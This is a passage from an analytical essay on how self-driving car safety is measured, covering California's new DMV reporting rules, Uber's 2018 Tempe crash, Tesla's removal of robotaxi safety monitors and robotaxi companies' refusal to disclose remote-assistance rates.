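The DMV's first draft, published in April 2025, kept disengagement reports for testing. The department took written comments until 9 June and held a hearing in San Francisco the next day, attended by manufacturers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies. The revised text dropped the disengagement reports. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that commenters wanted to replace them with reports of system failures, to avoid a burdensome number of reports about routine disengagements.

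The final statement of reasons shows that much of the pressure came from the industry, which it describes as "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reporting. Companies argued that disengagements, immobilisations and system failures all capture similar situations, in which the system stops driving, and that disengagements have the weakest connection with safety because drivers often switch the system off for routine or discretionary reasons. The California DMV accepted this argument and concluded that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that the new ones would reflect actual performance problems instead of cautious driving.

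Leaving out precautionary takeovers is a good idea in principle. The companies wanted the change, but independent researchers had also criticised disengagement counts.

The DMV's old definition was narrower than the department claims in its final statement, where it says companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones. The department itself had once stressed that the definition was not that broad. Precautionary takeovers were included in the figures because each company judged for itself what safe operation "required". The new rule has a narrower definition, but each company still decides which takeovers fit it.

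### Three invented takeovers

Suppose a company tests a car with a driver in San José, and the driver takes over three times in one afternoon.

In the first case, the car's lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) stops working. The system warns that it can't continue, and the driver takes the wheel.

In the second case, every part of the car is working. A cyclist is about to pull out around a parked van, but the system predicts that she will stay behind it, so the car doesn't slow down and the driver brakes.

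In the third case, a bus drives close beside a self-driving car. The car has detected the bus and is keeping a safe distance, but the driver feels uneasy and takes over.

| Takeover | Malfunction or degradation? | Kept the system from driving reliably? | Driver took over because of it? | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misjudged cyclist | Disputable | Disputable | Yes, if it counts as a failure | Depends on the company's classification |
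| Nervous driver | No | No | No | No |

The lidar fault is the easy case, but even it would be arguable if the car had a second lidar and could have carried on safely. The company might then say that the fault didn't keep the car from driving reliably.

A company could reasonably argue for leaving the cyclist incident out of its system failure reports. Nothing broke, the software ran as its engineers wrote it, and a wrong prediction isn't what people ordinarily mean by a malfunction. The prediction was also wrong for only about a second, which is hardly a failure to drive reliably "on a sustained basis".

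I think the rule is better read as covering her, because its definition of the driving task includes recognising other road users and preparing a response.

The list of causes that companies must choose from also suggests that system failures include more than broken parts. It includes software issues, construction and "actions of other road users".

The difference matters because misjudgements like this one are among the most important events for judging readiness. With nobody at the wheel, the car might have hit her. Under the old rule, the takeover was reportable if safe operation required it, so the new rule, read narrowly, would exclude some events that used to be reportable.

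If only the failures that the car detected in itself had counted, Waymo would have reported about 44 events in its 2016 filing instead of 124, and its improvement on the year before would have been 89% instead of 75%. This comparison is rough because the old and new categories don't match exactly, but counting only these failures would clearly overstate the progress of a company whose hardware improves faster than its driving.

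A company does not have to report a takeover if the driver intervened only out of nervousness. Someone at the company has to establish the reason afterwards, and can easily attribute a takeover to nervousness when the system had misjudged a cyclist.

### What an auditor would need

To check these classifications, an auditor would first need the total number of takeovers, which the rule doesn't require companies to disclose. Suppose a company has 1,000 takeovers in a month, of which 10 come from faults like the lidar's, 90 from misjudgements and 900 from caution. It could defend reporting either 10 system failures or 100, depending on whether it counted the misjudgements. Someone who saw only the reported number couldn't tell whether they were included.

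An auditor could detect underreporting with a fairly small sample. If the company reported only 10 of 100 misjudgements in 1,000 takeovers, an auditor who drew 100 of the other 990 takeovers at random would expect to find about nine misjudgements. If the company reported 100 and the auditor found none in a random sample of 100 from the remaining 900, the 3/N bound would put unreported misjudgements below about 3% of those 900, or 27 takeovers.

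For each takeover in the sample, the auditor would need the sensor record, the car's planned path, and the driver's reason for taking over, recorded before the engineers classified the event. The auditor should also judge each takeover without seeing the company's label.

Much of this evidence exists. For a reported system failure, the California DMV can demand up to 30 seconds of sensor information from before the event, including the distance to other road users and the closing speed, the system's braking and steering commands, and camera footage that shows what the system was tracking. In the cyclist's case, this information would show whether the car had detected her and whether it had begun to brake.

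But that power covers only system failures. To see the record of a takeover the company didn't report, the DMV would have to use its separate powers to request information about incidents, for instance after a credible report from the public. It would first have to hear about the incident, and an uneventful takeover on an empty street is unlikely to prompt a complaint.

Under the deployment rules, the California DMV can suspend the permit of a company that submits incorrect or misleading data. That threat should deter a company from hiding lidar faults, but it is less likely to deter one that applies the narrow reading openly and consistently, because the company can cite the wording in its defence.

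### Stuck cars

For cars without a driver, the closest equivalent of a takeover is an immobilisation, in which the car stops and a person has to get it moving again. Companies report the time and place, the vehicle, the road's speed limit, and how many minutes the car stood before someone at the scene or a remote driver drove it away. They also report what they tried first and who or what finally moved the car out of the lane, such as a remote driver, a firefighter or a tow truck.

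The company must also disclose whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stopped on railway tracks, and whether several of its cars got stuck within 50 metres of each other. This gives outsiders some idea of how serious a failure was, which the old disengagement form did not.

A stationary car in a traffic lane is also harder to explain away than a takeover, because other people can see it. It is unclear whether a car counts as immobilised if remote staff free it by sending it advice. The California DMV ties immobilisation to "manual intervention", meaning that a person drives the car, on the spot or remotely. Yet the reporting form lists a remote assistant's command among the ways of clearing the lane. If companies don't count the cars that remote advice frees, they can lower their immobilisation rate by hiring more remote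 staff, without improving the cars.

The biggest gain is that the new reports continue after a company starts commercial service, which the old ones did not. The company must report immobilisations and miles every quarter, so an outsider can calculate the rate of immobilisations per mile for the service the public uses.

### Hard braking

The hard-braking rule leaves the least to the company's judgement, because software can find reportable events in the logs without anyone deciding whether the braking was necessary. During testing, a company must report each time the self-driving system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A car that slows from 40 to 33 mph in 0.6 seconds meets the threshold.

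The weakness of the count is that hard braking may be the right response. When the California DMV revised the threshold after comments, it said it was concerned that reports of harmless or appropriate braking would mislead the public. It excluded slower roads, reasoning that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision at higher speeds.

Companies must also report what the system identified as the reason for braking, and one of the options is "no recognized object". Those events deserve the most attention, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may cause the driver behind to hit it. The label comes from the car's own perception system, so if that system mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the report will list a pedestrian.

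A company could reduce its count by programming the car to brake slightly more gently. This would be an improvement if the hard braking was needless, but dangerous if the car had to brake hard to avoid a crash.

The new counts can still miss events like the misjudged cyclist. The driver braked, not the system, so the event isn't reportable as hard braking. There was no collision, and a car with a test driver can't have an immobilisation. If the company decides that the system didn't malfunction, the DMV's data will record nothing about the event except the miles the car drove that day.

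Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. These notices provide a count of apparent violations that doesn't depend on how the company classifies events, but it includes only those an officer sees.

### A vetoed bill and the federal crash order

In 2024, California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 3061, which would have kept disengagement reports for test vehicles and extended them to deployed vehicles. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

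The bill would have made it harder for a company to improve its figures by moving its best cars out of testing. It would not have solved the problem of classification, because the company would still have decided which disengagements to report. It would also have suited driverless cars badly, since they have no test driver to take over and the system or remote staff would have started most of the remaining disengagements. The quarterly immobilisation reports cover some of the same problems, and outsiders can observe an immobilised car more easily than a disengagement.

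The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, counts crashes instead. Its Standing General Order 2021-01, last revised in June 2025 according to the DMV's rules, requires companies to report them. California now requires companies to send the DMV the full federal report for every reportable crash in the state. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, points out that the state's new duties overlap with the federal ones. For crashes, the overlap at least protects the public record if NHTSA rescinds the order, because the June 2025 requirements will continue to apply in California.

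Crashes are much harder to reclassify than takeovers because they often leave damage, witnesses and an insurance claim, and the company doesn't have to guess what would have happened without the driver. But a crash count leaves out every crash that a test driver prevented, so a poor system with an excellent driver can look safe.

Crash counts are also informative only after a lot of driving. In the last year of disengagement reports, Waymo drove about twice the 1.6 million crash-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, while Nuro drove about a tenth of that distance. For a small company that is still testing, the crash record can't establish whether the car is ready. The record becomes much more useful once a large fleet is driving without test drivers, but by then the company has already decided to remove them.

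## Cutting back human supervision: Uber in 2018 and Tesla since 2025

In autumn 2017 Uber reduced the staff in each of its self-driving test cars from two people to one, although its intervention rate was a reason not to. About five months later, on 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In January 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, without the safety monitors who had been riding in its robotaxis. It did not give an intervention rate when it announced the decision.

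### Uber's 13-mile target

The New York Times obtained 100 pages of company documents and made Uber's target public. As of March 2018, Uber was "struggling to meet its target of 13 miles" per intervention in Arizona, according to Slashdot's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*. Boing Boing (2018) reported 13 miles as the average the cars achieved, overstating their performance.

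The Times compared this with nearly 5,600 miles for Waymo in California. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because Waymo left out takeovers that it judged unnecessary after simulating them. According to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*, Uber's count a year earlier excluded accidental disengagements and those at the end of a journey, but still included takeovers for things like unclear lane markings and bad weather.

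The rate also depended heavily on the route. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reports that during one week in March 2017, the cars needed an intervention every 0.67 miles on Scottsdale Road and every 1.3 miles on a loop near Arizona State University. Uber could have nearly halved its rate by moving cars from Scottsdale Road to the loop.

Uber kept a separate count of takeovers that prevented a serious accident, which Morris (2017) puts at about one per 200 miles. This is much closer to a measure of readiness. Uber's fleet was driving itself about 22,000 miles a week by then, so its test drivers were making roughly 110 of these takeovers a week. If they caught 99% of the situations that needed a takeover, they still missed about one a week. Some of the misses would have ended harmlessly, but a fleet with this record depends on its test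 drivers to prevent serious accidents. The blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* mainly blames the Tempe crash on how Uber managed its test drivers, and adds that worse software creates more chances for a driver's lapse to end in disaster.

### From two operators to one

Uber's test cars used to carry two operators, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The operator in the driver's seat watched the road while the one in the passenger seat noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person, after fitting a tablet that made the note-taking simpler. Uber told the investigators that this was an operational decision that allowed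 it to run more test cars, and did not claim that the cars now needed less help.

The press accounts are harsher. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) cites a Times report that Uber made the change despite some employees' safety concerns. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees, one of whom compared the tablet work to looking at a phone for 10 to 15% of the drive. These sources are unnamed, but the NTSB agreed with their main point, concluding that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a layer of safety.

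### The one-second delay

Uber had also limited the car's ability to brake in an emergency. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking very abruptly. It then delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator. During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. If the danger remained, the car braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently.

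Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for nothing. This worry was reasonable, because Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. But Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

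Business Insider reports a second possible motive. In November 2017 Uber's product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They gave safety as the reason, but one employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The division's leaders were preparing to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who had considered closing the division. According to a Times report quoted by Boing Boing, the Arizona team wanted to give him a ride without any human intervention. The NTSB's findings cover the braking design but don't mention the demonstration.

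### Nineteen minutes without an intervention

The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, went through the one-second delay, and sounded the alarm with 0.2 seconds left.

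The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

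The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB didn't mention a mileage target in that statement, so the idea that the target contributed to the crash rests on the press reports.

The drive shows how little can be learned from an intervention count. The operator took over once, about 19 minutes before the crash, when the car warned her that it was disengaging. She then let it drive without interruption until 0.02 seconds before the crash, when she turned the wheel. The count would have given no reason to worry about those 19 minutes, although nobody was supervising the car for much of that time. Turning the wheel also switched the system off, so a bare count would record the fatal crash as one intervention, the same as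 a takeover for faded lane markings.

Uber's operators could grade each takeover. For ten seconds afterwards, the tablet showed them two icons, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for odd but harmless behaviour. This recorded more than California's form did, but operators could grade only the hazards they had seen.

The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing a system's failures as the failures become rarer. At 13 miles per intervention and an average of 25 mph, an operator would step in about every half hour, which is far too often for a car to drive alone but rare enough for the operator's attention to wander.

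Uber could have estimated how attentive its operators were, because every car had a camera pointed at the operator. Supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. The real number may have been much higher, because Uber mostly checked the video after someone had reported a problem.

### How the changes could lower Uber's rate

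In the earlier model, R = n × d + p (need for help, detection rate, precautionary interventions), several of Uber's decisions could have reduced R without making the car safer:

| Change | Possible effect on the count | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| One operator instead of two | Nobody else notices a hazard or keeps the driver alert, so d falls | Removes a backup |
| Delay before hard braking | Fewer false emergency stops for the operator to override, so p falls | Leaves real emergencies to the operator, so n rises |
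| Tuning for a smooth ride | Fewer takeovers because of discomfort, so p falls | The car may ignore real objects along with false ones |
| Rewarding miles without help | Operators hesitate to take over, so d and p fall | More missed interventions |

The braking delay is the most troubling of these because it made the car need more human help while possibly lowering the observed intervention rate. Whether the rate fell depends on how many of the new emergencies the operators caught.

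If these changes improved Uber's figure, they didn't raise it to 13 miles. But Uber later said, in a safety report described by Business Insider, that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Business Insider explains that when managers focus on miles driven without help, employees may feel pressure not to take control even when they should.

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, with two operators in each car and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It had removed the braking delay, and told the NTSB that false alarms hadn't increased. This doesn't prove the delay had been unnecessary, since the cars were now limited to 25 mph, down from 45.

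The intervention count was a useful warning before Tempe. A car that can't drive 13 miles without help isn't ready for less supervision, even if many of the takeovers are precautionary. Uber's managers had that figure when they were running cars with a single operator. But they couldn't have learned from the count that the operator in the Tempe crash had stopped watching the road.

### Who counts Tesla's interventions

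Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which requires the owner to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of it. Outsiders have therefore used owners' interventions to judge whether the robotaxis are ready, although different people count interventions by different rules.

The best-known count of disengagements comes from a volunteer website where Tesla owners log their drives. The site treats a disengagement as critical if the owner says it was for safety, such as to avoid a collision or stop the car from running a red light. It separately counts disengagements for a wrong lane or out of courtesy to other drivers. Owners classify each disengagement without a replay, so "critical" means that one person believed at the time that the car was about to do something dangerous.

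Using professional testers removes some of the variation between owners. AMCI Testing, an independent firm, drove more than 1,000 miles with FSD in 2024 and reported over 75 interventions, or about one every 13 miles. It counted the interventions its drivers considered necessary, a wider category than the website's critical interventions. With 75 events, the rate has a margin of error of about ±23% from chance alone, and Tesla has since replaced the software AMCI tested several times.

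Tesla's own regular safety reports count collisions instead. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) cites the company's claim that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, considers the company's method lax. Even if the figure is right, it describes FSD with an owner ready to take over, so it doesn't measure how safe the software would be alone. Redactions in the federal crash records also still limit what the public can learn about the crashes, according to *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026).

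### Why volunteer counts mislead

Owners who log their drives for a public website are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most owners. They may install updates sooner, know the system better, and forgive more of its mistakes. Some may log only memorable drives, which would make the system look worse, while others may prefer to post long runs without a takeover, which would make it look better.

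A larger problem is that owners decide where to switch the system on. Suppose an owner has a ten-mile commute, and FSD mishandles one junction on every fifth trip. In 100 trips she makes 20 critical interventions there and two elsewhere, or one per 45 miles overall. She then learns to switch FSD off a quarter mile before the junction and on again a quarter mile after it. In the next 100 trips she logs 950 miles and two critical interventions, or one per 475 miles, a tenfold improvement even though the software hasn't changed.

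A robotaxi without a monitor would have to drive through that junction or route around it. Apple's planned takeovers before construction zones caused a similar gap in its California figures. The tracker can still help if many of the same owners drive the same routes before and after an update, but a falling rate across all volunteers may only mean they have learned where the software fails.

The mix of roads also changes over time. According to Motorhead, the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. City streets are harder, so the overall intervention rate could rise while the software improves on both kinds of road.

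### Austin with monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service opened to invited riders in Austin in June 2025, with a monitor in the front passenger seat ready to intervene. Within weeks, NHTSA had contacted the company about videos of the cars braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

These monitors could have provided much better data than the volunteers. They were employees riding in the cars that Tesla wanted to run unsupervised, and Tesla knew how far each car had driven. The natural evidence for removing the monitors would have been a log of every intervention, with a replay of what the car would have done otherwise. Tesla may well have kept such a log, but it didn't publish one when it removed them.

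Electrek recounts that Tesla chief executive Elon Musk promised every month from September to December 2025 that the monitors would be gone by the end of the year. In December he also announced tests with nobody in the car. The first passenger rides without monitors took place on 22 January 2026.

Musk's post that day congratulated Tesla's AI team and invited engineers to apply for jobs. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the team, wrote that Tesla was starting with a few unsupervised cars among the monitored ones and that "the ratio will increase over time", according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Neither man gave an intervention rate, a safety threshold or a number of test miles in his post.

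Elluswamy's plan is a sensible way to remove supervision, because a fault that the monitors had masked by stepping in would at first affect only a few cars. But the plan works as a safeguard only if Tesla had decided in advance what result would make it stop, and it is unclear from the post whether it had. Tesla also had a commercial reason to go ahead. Its car sales were declining, and its shares rose by as much as 4% that day, according to TTNews.

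The first rides weren't fully unsupervised either. The Drive reported that monitors followed the robotaxis in other Tesla cars. Because Tesla had moved the supervisors out of the taxis, a count of interventions made inside them would have fallen to zero regardless of how well the cars drove. Remote staff can also drive a car that gets stuck.

### Crashes since the monitors left

The public can at least count the robotaxis' crashes from federal crash reports. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, all with monitors aboard. Motorhead's November 2026 tally lists 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 19 with monitors and 24 without. According to Motorhead, the driverless fleet had driven nearly 2 million miles by the end of September.

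| | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, July to November 2025 | 9 | about 500,000 | about 55,000 |
| Without monitors, January to September 2026 | 24 | nearly 2 million | about 83,000 |

The first row leaves out ten of the 19 monitored crashes because they have no matching mileage. Both mileages come from outside analysts, and Motorhead doesn't show where its figure comes from.

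The observed crash rate was lower without monitors, but there were so few crashes that chance could explain the difference. The true driverless rate could plausibly be from about a third of the monitored rate to 1.4 times it.

If the monitors had been preventing nine crashes out of ten, removing them from otherwise unchanged cars would have raised the crash rate tenfold, and that range is inconsistent with so large a rise. Perhaps the monitors prevented few crashes, or the software had improved by January. Tesla may also have given the driverless cars easier trips, or people in following cars and remote centres may have taken over part of the monitors' work. We can't tell from the crash counts which of these explanations are correct.

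The monthly figures look worse for Tesla. Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September, and argues that crashes grew faster than mileage. The monthly average rose two and a half times, probably not by chance alone. But if monthly mileage rose as much, the crash rate stayed the same. Public mileage figures for each month would show whether it did.

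Critics also compare the robotaxis with human drivers. Jacobs estimates that human drivers have about one crash per 200,000 miles, allowing for unreported ones, which would mean the driverless Teslas crash about 2.4 times as often. The comparison is rough because the federal reports include events that few drivers would report. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September 2026 case in Dallas in which a car hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a rider said they had sought medical care. The case was listed as a minor injury with hospitalisation.

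The newest figures are for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in its first two months of service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of these happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h, while the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver. Neither article gives a mileage for its headline count, so the count can't be converted to a crash rate.

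Nobody outside Tesla can compare the monitors' intervention rate with the harm since they left, because Tesla has not published that rate. The owners' tracker is not a substitute, since it covers other cars, other roads and drivers who choose when to switch the system on. If Tesla published the monitors' interventions and miles for each software version, along with its estimate of how many interventions prevented a crash, outsiders could check that estimate against the crashes of driverless cars running the same version in the same parts of Austin.

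## Remote help for driverless taxis

A robotaxi without a safety monitor still gets help from staff in an office. *Remote assistance* is advice or commands that a person outside a driverless vehicle sends to it. On 3 February, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies how often their vehicles need this help, but none gave a figure.

### How a car gets help

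The companies' replies describe similar systems. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the company's remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The remote staff can send information or advice, but they can't steer, brake or accelerate.

Motional's reply describes a robotaxi that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends a request with a proposed plan. A remote agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car's software then checks the suggestion against current sensor data and doesn't carry it out if, for example, an object is in the path.

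Waymo's agents wait in a common pool and don't watch any particular car. When a request comes in, the system assigns it to an agent with the right certification, who usually deals with it in seconds. Some requests are only about whether the car is empty or clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle. In its reply, Waymo cites a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

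Each answered request is a handover of one decision, because the car starts it. The car therefore has to detect the problem itself. A test driver can take over when the car makes a mistake it hasn't detected, but a remote agent who isn't watching can't. If the software classifies a flooded street as merely wet, it won't send a request. A low request rate may therefore mean that the car rarely needs help or that it rarely detects when it does.

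Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers a request for remote help, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Safety is only part of readiness, because a robotaxi that stops and waits whenever it is confused may never hit anyone but can still strand its passengers or block a fire engine.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the car over a network link. Six of the seven companies told Markey that they don't do this. Waymo has a tool that could move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, but has used it only in training.

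Tesla is the exception in allowing direct control, which it describes in its reply as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph if the car's own system grants access.

Network delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Remote driving also creates a new kind of accident. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had sent NHTSA a crash report classed as a remote operator collision.

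Remote agents can also give wrong advice. Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions. But Markey's office points to an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, even though the car could have declined the advice. Remote help has this weakness in general because cars request it when they can't settle a question alone, which is also when they are least able to recognize a wrong answer.

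### Why the disengagement count can stay at zero

Self-driving mode stays on during remote assistance, so a car can request help 15 times in a day and still record no disengagements. Without remote staff, the same car might spend most of the day stopped at the first blocked lane.

In its February letter, Markey's office cites a 2021 Reuters report about a former Waymo remote operator, who said he had to "disengage" the system and step in about 30 times a day. That is more than the 21 disengagements Waymo reported for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles.

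The letter calls the discrepancy unexplained. He and Waymo most likely counted different things, since California's rule left out routine events. But he was one anonymous source, and he used the word "disengage", so he may have been describing more than advice. California's new reporting rules cover cars that get stuck but don't require a count of requests for help.

### Cruise's two figures

Cruise gave a figure under pressure in November 2023. It had just halted its driverless service when the New York Times reported that its workers stepped in every 2.5 to five miles. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people familiar with the operations. It also reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Nexa (2023), an internet research centre in Turin, reproduces the passage.

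Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied two days later on Hacker News, a technology forum, that the cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time on average in complex urban environments. Gizmodo reported that a spokesperson then told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles.

The company confirmed the upper part of the Times's range but disputed what the number meant. Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) reports Vogt's explanation that the number counted sessions started by the cars. A car often requested help before it was clear that it needed any, and in many cases it resolved the problem before a human looked. Many other sessions were requests for a quick confirmation.

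Both of Cruise's figures can describe the same driving. Suppose that a car averages 12 mph, starts a session every 4.5 miles, and needs 40 seconds of help each time:

| Way of stating it | Figure |
|---|---|
| Per mile | One session every 4.5 miles |
| Per minute | One session every 22.5 minutes |
| Per three-mile ride | Two sessions for every three rides |
| Share of driving time | 3% |

A car that is on its own 97% of the time sounds almost independent. A taxi that calls the office on most trips doesn't.

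The share of time is also a worse guide to how the car is improving. It would halve if agents took 20 seconds per session instead of 40, even though the car would need help just as often. If the car drove at 24 mph and still had a session every 4.5 miles, the share would double to 6%, because each mile would take half as long. The number of sessions per mile avoids both problems, but it counts a two-second confirmation the same as a ten-minute rescue.

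Cruise also said that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. If each car needs help 2 to 4% of the time, an assistant would be busy for between 30% and 80% of a shift, so the company's figures are at least consistent with each other. The Times's figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle presumably covered the whole operations staff.

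Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes Vogt as adding that the share was already so low that there wasn't "a huge cost benefit" to reducing it much further. So a flat help rate may mean that the technology has stalled, or only that remote staff are cheap.

### Seven companies and no rate

Markey's letter contained 14 questions. In question 1(c), he asked how often remote assistance sessions occurred, for example per mile or per trip, and in what share of sessions human input changed the car's driving plan. The question was well designed because that share would separate real changes of plan from quick confirmations.

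| Company | What it answered about frequency |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency "varies"; it offered a private briefing on confidential details |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, and without a standard the figures aren't comparable and could mislead; also confidential |
| Motional | Gave only the mix of causes |
| Nuro | Details could create security risks, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information |
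| Tesla | Skipped the question; said that some of Markey's inquiries would expose trade secrets |
| Waymo | The raw number is "not material"; also a trade secret |
| Zoox | Gave neither a figure nor a reason |

Motional came closest to giving data. In 2022, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions, and they now account for about 6%. Motional presents this as progress, and it may well be, but a share can't show whether the total fell. Suppose the cars used to make 100 requests per 1,000 miles, 90 of them about obstacles. A 6% share would now mean a total of about 11 requests if the other 10 had stayed constant, but 1,500 if the 90 obstacle requests had.

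### Waymo's argument

Waymo gave the fullest answer. It wrote that improvements to its system had "materially reduced" help requests per mile, and that the system resolves the vast majority of requests before a human agent answers. It gave no numbers for either claim.

Both claims are plausible, and Vogt had described similar early requests at Cruise. But the second claim supports publishing more numbers rather than none. Suppose Waymo's cars send 1,000 requests, agents answer 100, and 30 of those answers change the car's plan. Publishing all three numbers would make Waymo look much better than publishing only the first, and Markey had asked for more than the first.

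Waymo can't easily argue that the rate at which its cars request remote help is unimportant while citing a fall in that rate as evidence of improvement. It had been similarly inconsistent about disengagements. The rate may also have fallen because Waymo added miles on easier roads or set its cars to ask for help less readily.

Waymo argues that its request rates, which it breaks down by city and time of day, are trade secrets because competitors could use them to learn about its engineering progress and expansion plans. That is a fair reason to keep the breakdown private, but one annual average for the whole fleet would reveal far less. An outside auditor could also check the average in confidence, given the kind of access Waymo has already allowed. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at a remote assistance site observing training and operations, as part of an audit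 that also checked whether the agents' work counted as assistance or as remote driving.

Nuro's worry about security makes sense for details of its network, but it's hard to see how an attacker could use the number of requests per mile.

May Mobility has the best objection to ranking companies by how often their cars request remote help. One company's cars might send a request at every unexpected traffic cone, while another's might wait until they have stood still for five minutes, so the ranking would be as misleading as the Californian ones. It would also penalise caution, since a car that asks before driving past a fire engine is safer than one that guesses, and it would give companies a reason to make their cars ask less often.

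A common definition of a session would solve the first problem. To solve the second, companies would also need to report when a car got stuck or broke a traffic law without requesting help. These cases are equivalent to missed interventions, and reporting them would reveal if a company had lowered its request rate by making its cars continue when they should have requested help.

### Markey's and Cummings's case for disclosure

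Markey argues that if the cars frequently need guidance, the companies' claims of autonomy are doubtful, and that the public deserves to know. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told WIRED that the companies hide the figures "because then it would make it clear how not-capable these systems really are", Futurism reports.

I think the silence of all seven companies is weak evidence for her view. A company with a very low rate could gain customers by announcing it, but one with a respectable rate could reasonably expect bad press. In 2023 Cruise admitted to helping its cars 2 to 4% of the time and got headlines about robotaxis that rely on humans.

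Frequent help also doesn't make a car dangerous. In his letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) concedes that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. If operators often had to change the cars' plans, that would show that the cars can't yet run the service alone, a narrower conclusion than Cummings's. But a buyer or a city needs to know this when a company calls its service fully autonomous, and the companies' objections don't justify withholding even a fleet-wide average.

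### What 70 agents can tell an outsider

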